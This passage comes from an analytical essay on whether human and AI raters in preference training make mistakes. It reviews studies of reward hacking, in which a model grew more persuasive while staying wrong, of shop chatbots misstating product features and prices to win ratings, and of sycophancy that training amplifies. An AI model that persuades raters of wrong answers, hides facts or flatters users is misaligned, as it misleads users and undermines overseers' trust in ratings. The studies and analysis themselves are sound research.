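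They then cut the passages again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as they define it. They conclude that the original result was fragile, since a different model or prompt was enough to remove the hacking. That is reasonable as far as accuracy goes, but Wen and colleagues reported that their model became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from this second run whether raters would have fallen for the model's wrong answers.

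The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that they had intentionally withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't had the whole text. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they had never prompted or rewarded a model for deceiving people. The point about busy raters is fair, and a reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for someone who can't look anything up. But that doesn't justify hiding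 the passage from the model answering the question. The judges in the earlier experiments had help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues had also presented their method as standard training, without mentioning in the paper that they shortened the passages.

Neither side has tested whether people approve more wrong answers from a model trained with the full passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the specialised reward model. Their repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and those wrong answers could have become more convincing. Suppose raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Out of 100 answers, raters would approve about 24 wrong ones before training ($51 \times 0.467$) and about 20 after it ($28 \times 0.702$), because the model would give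 fewer wrong answers.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

The raters in these experiments judged answers that were already right or wrong. The customers' ratings in the simulated shop of *RLHS* were partly forecasts, so they are a better test of instrumental error. Liang, Hu and colleagues gave each customer one feature that they had to have and three products to choose from. They scored the customer's purchase by the formula

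$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if the product has it} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the price the customer paid and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest product with the feature. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and two of the three have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper of these is worth 1, and buying the dearer one is worth $1438/1860$, or about 0.77. Buying the third television is worth −1, however cheap it is.

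A language model playing the customer (Llama-3.1-70B) talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. Liang and colleagues trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. When the customers compared the shops before learning how their purchases had turned out, one chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. When they compared the shops after learning whether the product they had bought met their requirement, the same kind of chatbot had a satisfaction rating of only 0.41, but an average utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of a much larger one.

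A theorem in the paper gives an idea of how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. Suppose that each further step counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, and that the reward for a single step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the steps they haven't seen can change the difference between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

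With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 for an evaluator who sees no consequences, about 1.1 for one who sees 20 steps of them, and about 0.05 for one who sees 50. So the guarantee is weak for advice whose harm takes many steps to appear.

Liang and colleagues then tried two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after choosing a product. Buyers then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

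| What the chatbot was trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings given before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The gap between users' ratings before and after they learned the outcome measures the result of the correction test almost directly. At first, people who used the chatbot trained on early ratings rated it about as highly as the others rated theirs. When they learned the outcome, their average rating fell by more than a point, although they still needed the same feature. Many of their first ratings were therefore instrumental errors, because they had valued the conversation as a means to a suitable purchase and wrongly believed it had led to one. That belief usually rested on a factual error about the product. The other chatbot's average rating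 hardly changed, so there is little sign that its users had based their first ratings on false beliefs.

The study has some limits as a test of what people want. The researchers gave participants a requirement to shop for, and the participants had no money of their own at stake, so returning a television cost them nothing. Participants only tried out the finished chatbots, and all the ratings used in training came from a language model. Liang and colleagues compared that model's preferences with people's in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority in all ten. But even if the true rate of agreement were only 80%, that result would occur about one time in nine.

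Customers who learn the outcome can also lower a rating that wasn't an error. For example, a chatbot might honestly say it doesn't know whether a cheap television has 8K resolution, and the customer might buy it anyway and find that it doesn't. This matters less for training than for judging individual ratings, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over many customers.

A more worrying problem is that customers only found out about the product they had bought. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the customer that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. This purchase scored about 0.81 by the formula. The customer will be pleased to learn that the racks adjust, and will still believe that no cheaper model had them. If the customer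 would have marked the chatbot down after learning about the $770 model, the rating fails the correction test, but we can't tell that from the second rating. Liang and colleagues accept that such partial hindsight may still reward a chatbot for hiding or misstating prices.

### How often raters are right

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. The raters could search the web, and on average they were right 75.1% of the time, measured against labels from more careful human raters.

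Five or six people checked each sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If individual raters made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. So people often made the same mistakes, or some sentences were hard for everyone, and hiring more raters would remove only some of the errors.

An AI system that searched for evidence did better than the people, at 87.7%. It was much less reliable when its repeated attempts disagreed. On the 280 sentences where they disagreed most, the system was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised the overall accuracy to 89.3% by leaving those sentences to people, and to 91.3% by also showing people the evidence that the system had found.

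When the system showed raters its verdict, explanation and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on it too much and made mistakes by following it. Raters who see only the evidence can correct their own false beliefs, but those who also see a verdict may just replace one false belief with another from the system. Even evidence alone stopped helping once raters had more practice.

Explanations from the model that wrote the answer don't seem to help people much either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

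Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to judge a model's answers at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. When the raters also saw the model's reasoning, they caught 71.7% of these mistakes before preference training but only 60.2% after it. This resembles what Wen and colleagues found, but here a missing passage can't explain the result. However, the raters were language models, and their agreement with the students was only moderate.

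Across seven models, the most accurate tended to give the least helpful reasoning for spotting errors. This may be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult to spot anyway. Zhu and colleagues partly allow for this by separating the answers that raters could judge without the model's reasoning from those they couldn't. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style or adding statements of confidence didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as the results of a fact check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

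Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that having time to look things up doesn't always help people catch mistakes. They told people that a model, an older version of GPT-4, was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, people became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it had got wrong, but there was no overall benefit. These results matter for the informed-desire view because they show that raters with access to the facts may still not learn them, and may become more confident in a factual error.

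AI raters also have trouble judging answers when they don't have the correct one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested them on questions about solar cell measurements, with correct answers calculated from 45,441 experimental records. Without those answers, the best judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two weaker judges accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. Giving the best judge relevant passages made almost no difference. A developer who trains on these verdicts because they believe the verdicts track correctness is making an instrumental error, whether or not we say that an AI judge has beliefs and desires.

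### Approving what nobody can follow

A rater can be right to approve an answer they can't check. Suppose an AI model writes a million-line proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step, accepts it. Leila, a mathematician, approves the proof without reading it. She correctly believes that the theorem has a valid proof. Correcting any false beliefs she has would not change her rating, so the rating is not an error, even though no human could have confirmed each line.

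Leila still needs to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. If the model has added an assumption that makes the problem easier, it has proved a different theorem, and her approval is a factual error even though every line is valid. If she also wanted to understand why the theorem is true, the proof gives her only part of what she wanted, and she could reasonably rate it below a shorter one that she can follow.

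Omar approves the same proof because it is neatly laid out. If he learned that neatness doesn't show that a proof is valid, he would have no reason to approve it, so his rating rests on an instrumental error. On the informed-desire view, the rating is correct, because he would also approve the proof if he knew it was valid. The difference matters to a developer because if Omar rates a thousand proofs this way, the reward model will learn to give neat layouts higher scores, even if every proof he saw was valid.

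Raters can also fail to reward a correct answer because they can't confirm it. When Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on correctness alone, it chose the right answer more often but didn't learn to argue well, and raters often said they were unsure. Their uncertainty was a sensible response to a weak argument and involved no false belief. But training on those ratings would teach the model that a correct answer brings little reward without a persuasive argument.

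*UQ* (2025) collected unsolved questions that people had asked online and put them to the leading models of the time. Automatic checks passed answers to 144 of the questions. Human experts could judge the answers to 91 of them, and most were wrong, often because they cited references that didn't exist. Given that record, a calibrated rater would reject most of the answers to the other 53, and might well reject a correct one.

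## Whether users who reward agreement with their false beliefs are mistaken

Unlike a rater who checks a program to find out whether it works, someone who tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure their cold already has an opinion. On the Humean view, they make a mistake in rewarding a reply that agrees if they took the agreement as a sign that they were right, but not if they enjoyed it for its own sake.

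Users of both kinds click the same button, so training treats them alike. The word "sycophancy" doesn't distinguish them either. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use it for agreeing with a false claim but also for overpraising someone or withholding criticism, neither of which requires the user to hold a false belief.

### How a taste for agreement makes a model more agreeable

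Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. One of their test questions is whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. (It can't.) Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training looks for a policy that scores well without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{kr}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number $k$ measures how hard training pushes. The share of answers that agree with the user then changes by

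$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, e^{kr})}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the original model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{kr}$ than correcting ones. Training therefore increases sycophancy when agreeing answers make up more than their share of the high-reward answers.

Suppose the original model agrees with the user about muscle in 40% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 60%. Every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and $k = 1$. Agreeing answers then get a weight of $e$, about 2.72, and correcting answers get a weight of 1. The covariance is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 1.72 = 0.41$ and $Z$ is 1.69, so agreement rises by $0.41 / 1.69 = 0.24$, from 40% to 64%. With $k = 2$, it would reach 83%.

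Training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher average score. If a tenth of the corrections score 5 and the rest still score 0, agreeing answers still average 1 against 0.5 for corrections. Gentle training with $k = 0.2$ raises agreement slightly, to 41%, but training with $k = 1$ favours the high-scoring corrections so strongly that agreement falls to 10%. A few agreeing answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect. A model that never agrees with the user about muscle has no agreeing answers for training to favour, so a model that consistently gets the facts right is fairly safe from learning to agree, whatever its raters like.

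The scores come from comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on such mixed pairs by the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If raters follow the standard choice rule, $B$ equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Raters who pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time have a $B$ of about 1, the same gap as in the muscle example. So a moderate preference for agreement is enough to take the model from 40% to 64%.

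A majority preference for agreement isn't always enough, though. Suppose that three out of four agreeing answers beat the correction 73% of the time, but the fourth is so fawning that it wins only 2% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in about 55% of comparisons. But the fourth answer's log-odds are −3.9, which brings $B$ down to about −0.2, and the reward model learns to score agreement lower on average. (If the raters' choices don't fit the rule, the sign of $B$ can mislead, unless $B$ is large compared with the reward model's errors.)

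### How often the reward favours agreement

To find out how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user had either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all 128 with existing, publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers supporting the mistake scored higher on average.

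They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model trained with full RLHF also agreed with users more often than the model it started from.

These results support the theory, but the reward still favoured the truth on most of the questions. The reward models had at most about seven billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The 128 answers are also a problem, because the instruction to support the user probably produced a more encouraging style, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for encouragement, and a rater with that preference would be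 just as happy with an encouraging correction.

### Sharing the belief or liking the support

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The rater may share the belief and pick the agreeing answer because it seems true, or may know it is false but like an answer that is supportive and spares the user embarrassment. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and co-workers, which found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

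The two reasons produce the same $B$ and the same trained model, but a Humean judges them differently. A rater who thinks muscle turns into fat and wants to reward correct answers has made a factual error. A rater who knows that it doesn't may still make an instrumental error if she approves the comforting answer because she wrongly thinks it will get the user back to the gym. If she approves it only because she likes kind replies, she has made no error.

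Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person always holds the misconception in question and independent raters would hold it less often. Testing this would be useful, but people also enjoy support more when it is for them. Comparing the two groups therefore wouldn't cleanly separate raters who reward agreement because they hold the misconception from those who reward it because they enjoy the support. Independent raters don't help much with popular misconceptions either, since many of them will hold those too.

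The same difference affects what a developer can say about a remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers. If $m_1$ is no greater than $m_0$, no penalty is necessary. In the first muscle example, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at 40%. For raters who shared the belief, this moves the model towards what they wanted all along. For raters who like support, it overrides what they wanted. The developer may have good grounds for doing that, such as what the user or the public wants, but can't claim to be correcting the raters' mistake.

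Some ratings that favour agreement are accurate, since users make no mistake when they reward a chatbot for agreeing with something true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but that ties are common and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. A reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to score agreement highly in general, including when the user is wrong.

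### Agreement that nobody rewarded

Ratings can't explain all sycophancy, because some of it is present before anyone rates a model's answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. The earliest version in each family was a base model, trained only to predict text. Some later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and others had also been through preference training.

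Yao and colleagues put a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" in front of multiple-choice questions. They measured how far the suggestion pushed the model towards B separately from how strongly it had favoured its own answer. Suppose the suggestion lowers two models' log-odds for their own answer over B by 2 each. The model that started at 3 keeps its answer, while the one that started at 1 switches to B. If we count only changed answers, the first model looks more independent than it is.

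Every base model was open to suggestion in this sense. A professor's opinion influenced each model more than the opinion of a stranger who usually gets these things wrong, although the difference was small before later training. Just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. The released models gave up 6% to 52% of their correct answers even on the fifth of questions where they had been firmest. This tendency to back down was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage.

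The experiment used mostly small models that answered with a single letter and didn't reason first, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current models. But if a model already backs down before training on any preferences, a developer could remove every mistaken rating and still have a model that backs down. In that case, there may be no rater whose beliefs or desires are at fault.

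Raters may also make a model agree more by rewarding something else, such as warmth. The title of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* states its main finding. The study compared each model's answers with and without a user's wrong guess, to count only the extra errors that came with the guess. Suppose a rater always picks the kinder of two correct replies. She has no false beliefs and never rewards a false statement, yet a model that learns warmth from her may become more likely to confirm other people's mistakes. If the developer expected the model to learn only warmth, the developer made the error.

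### What people approve of in an agreeable chatbot

The most prominent study of users, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is about quarrels. It first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had decided that each of these posters had.

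Three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants compared replies that endorsed the participant's behaviour with replies that criticised it. Some participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes, while 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who received endorsement felt 25% more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

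People may have given the higher ratings because they wanted support or because they wanted a fair verdict. But participants often called the agreeable chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment the endorsement had more effect on people who thought its source was objective. Someone who only wants comfort doesn't need to think the chatbot is impartial, so some of these people apparently believed it would have told them if they had been in the wrong. On the Reddit posts, the models failed to do so about half the time.

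Other researchers check this by showing a model both sides of the same quarrel. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), siding with both parties is the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the model's two moral judgements are inconsistent. A participant who learned that the chatbot would also have endorsed their opponent might well stop treating its endorsement as a verdict, though they might still be glad of the sympathy.

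Calling the ratings errors is difficult for two reasons. First, the comparison replies were critical rather than neutral, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being told off. Second, in the live chats, nobody had an independent account of who was to blame. Hume also traced virtue and vice to feeling, so for him blame isn't simply a fact that the participant could get wrong. But a quarrel also involves ordinary facts, such as how hurt the other person is and whether an apology would mend things, and the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A participant who wants to keep a friend but rewards the chatbot for advice that will end the friendship has made an instrumental error, whoever was to blame.

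Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compare what people say they want with what they like. They cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. In their own two experiments, they gave about 400 people a version of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Some versions had instructions about how agreeable to be, and they ran standard tests on these before the experiments.

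| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after a user kept pressing a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

(A fourth version was milder, giving support first and then gentle criticism.) People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. This doesn't show that people say they want the truth and then reward falsehood, because neither task required anyone to reward agreement with a false belief. The participants weren't answering the factual questions in the table. One group discussed topics on which well-informed people disagree, such as whether a four-day week should become the standard. The other group got feedback on emails, one of which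 complained about receiving the wrong headphones. The quality of the finished emails also didn't differ significantly, so someone who preferred the pleasanter feedback may have lost nothing they cared about.

People don't seem to want as much agreement as possible. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and the two sycophantic ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users rated a more sycophantic version slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. The paper suggests that companies may already have set their models to the amount of agreement users like. That would explain why people rate a model lower when it agrees less but not higher when it agrees more.

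OpenAI appears to have overshot that amount in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and soon withdrew the update because it was too sycophantic. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a backlash from users and quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it." Shapira and colleagues report that OpenAI explained it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals during training.

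On one Humean reading, users discovered a mistake. A person might be pleased when a chatbot praises their business plan, and reward it. After it praises everything else they show it, they realise that its praise was no evidence that the plan was good. But users might instead have tired of flattery they had really enjoyed, as they might tire of a song, and that wouldn't make their earlier ratings wrong. The people who complained may also not have been the ones who gave the ratings. Still, the episode shows that users can disapprove of a model overall even when its individual replies are rated highly, which is a good reason for a developer not to rely on those ratings.

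*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some users aren't mistaken. It reports five studies with 3,075 people in all. A majority preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they said this was because they felt understood, not because its advice was more useful. If so, learning that the advice was no better wouldn't change their choice. But feeling understood can itself depend on a belief about the chatbot. Users also might not expect the chatbot to make dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying, and they would probably mind this effect.

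### What agreement is worth as a sign of being right

It isn't foolish to treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence. How good the evidence is depends on how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, planned an experiment in which an AI agrees with 75% of people's correct answers, and with either 25% or 45% of their wrong ones. Suppose a user thinks she has an even chance of being right, and the AI agrees with her. If it agrees with 25% of wrong answers, her chance of being right is now

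$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25} = 75\%.$$

If it agrees with 45% of wrong answers, her chance of being right is $0.75/1.20$, or about 63%. If it agreed with everyone, her chance would still be 50%, and she would learn nothing from its agreement.

A user who knows how readily the AI agrees can give its agreement the right weight. If she then rewards an answer that turns out to be false, her guess was calibrated but wrong. A user who mistakes the 45% version for the 25% version has a false belief about the AI, and will reward its agreement too much. The people who described Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbots as objective probably made the same kind of mistake.

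Agreement can also mislead people when it contains nothing false. The experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) adapted a puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. In the classic version, they learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two and try 8, 10, 12, which also fits. But the rule is only that each number is larger than the one before, so examples that fit their guess will never show them it is wrong. Among the 557 participants, who got feedback from AI systems, an ordinary language model held back discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People discovered the rule five times as often when the examples were an unbiased sample of those that fit it.

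Someone who keeps giving a thumbs-up to examples that fit their guess is making an instrumental error, because they want to find the rule and wrongly think these examples are getting them closer. Each example is accurate, so checking them one by one wouldn't help. The user needs to know how the AI chose them.

### What happens when people learn the truth

In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. All 2,610 participants used the same chatbot, which was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Different groups saw different banners above the chat, or none. One said only that the chatbot was an AI, and another warned about sycophancy.

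The change in opinion suggests that people's view of the chatbot had depended partly on not knowing what it was like. The lack of any change in its influence does not necessarily contradict Hume, who thought that his longing for a fruit would cease once someone convinced him of his mistake. The banner was about the chatbot in general, so a participant could believe it and still think that the chatbot happened to be right about their own quarrel. To apply the correction test, we would have to correct the belief that the chatbot had endorsed and then ask for a new rating.

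Caprini and colleagues designed their experiment to do roughly that. Their plan, registered in May 2026, was for 800 American adults to answer multiple-choice questions about English and mathematics, or about American social groups. Each person then sees an AI's answer to the same question and gives it up to five stars. The AI may agree or disagree with them, and may be right or wrong. Half of the participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's, and the other half learn it only afterwards.

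Suppose that people who got a question wrong, and don't know it, give 4 stars to an AI that agrees with them and 2 to one that gives the correct answer. If people who made the same mistake but have since been told the answer give 1 star for agreement and 4 for the correct answer, most of the uninformed ratings were factual errors. If they also give 4 and 2, people want agreement even when they know it is false, and the Humean has nothing to correct. A result in between, such as 2.5 and 3, would suggest that people want both agreement and the correct answer. Because the informed and uninformed raters are different people, the comparison would give an average and wouldn't identify which users had made a mistake.

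The plan also compares a wrong answer that matches the participant's own with a different wrong answer. Someone who knows that both are wrong has no reason to prefer the matching one as a guide to the truth. If they rate it higher anyway, they may like agreement for its own sake, or they may just find their own mistake more forgivable than somebody else's.

Even clear results would need careful interpretation, because Caprini and colleagues pay participants for correct answers, which gives participants a reason to want the truth that people don't have in most conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to hang up on their sister after an argument may care much less about being correct than a person taking a paid quiz. Someone who asks about antibiotics for a cold may care more, because they will see within a few days whether they have recovered, though they might wrongly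 credit the antibiotics when the cold goes away by itself.
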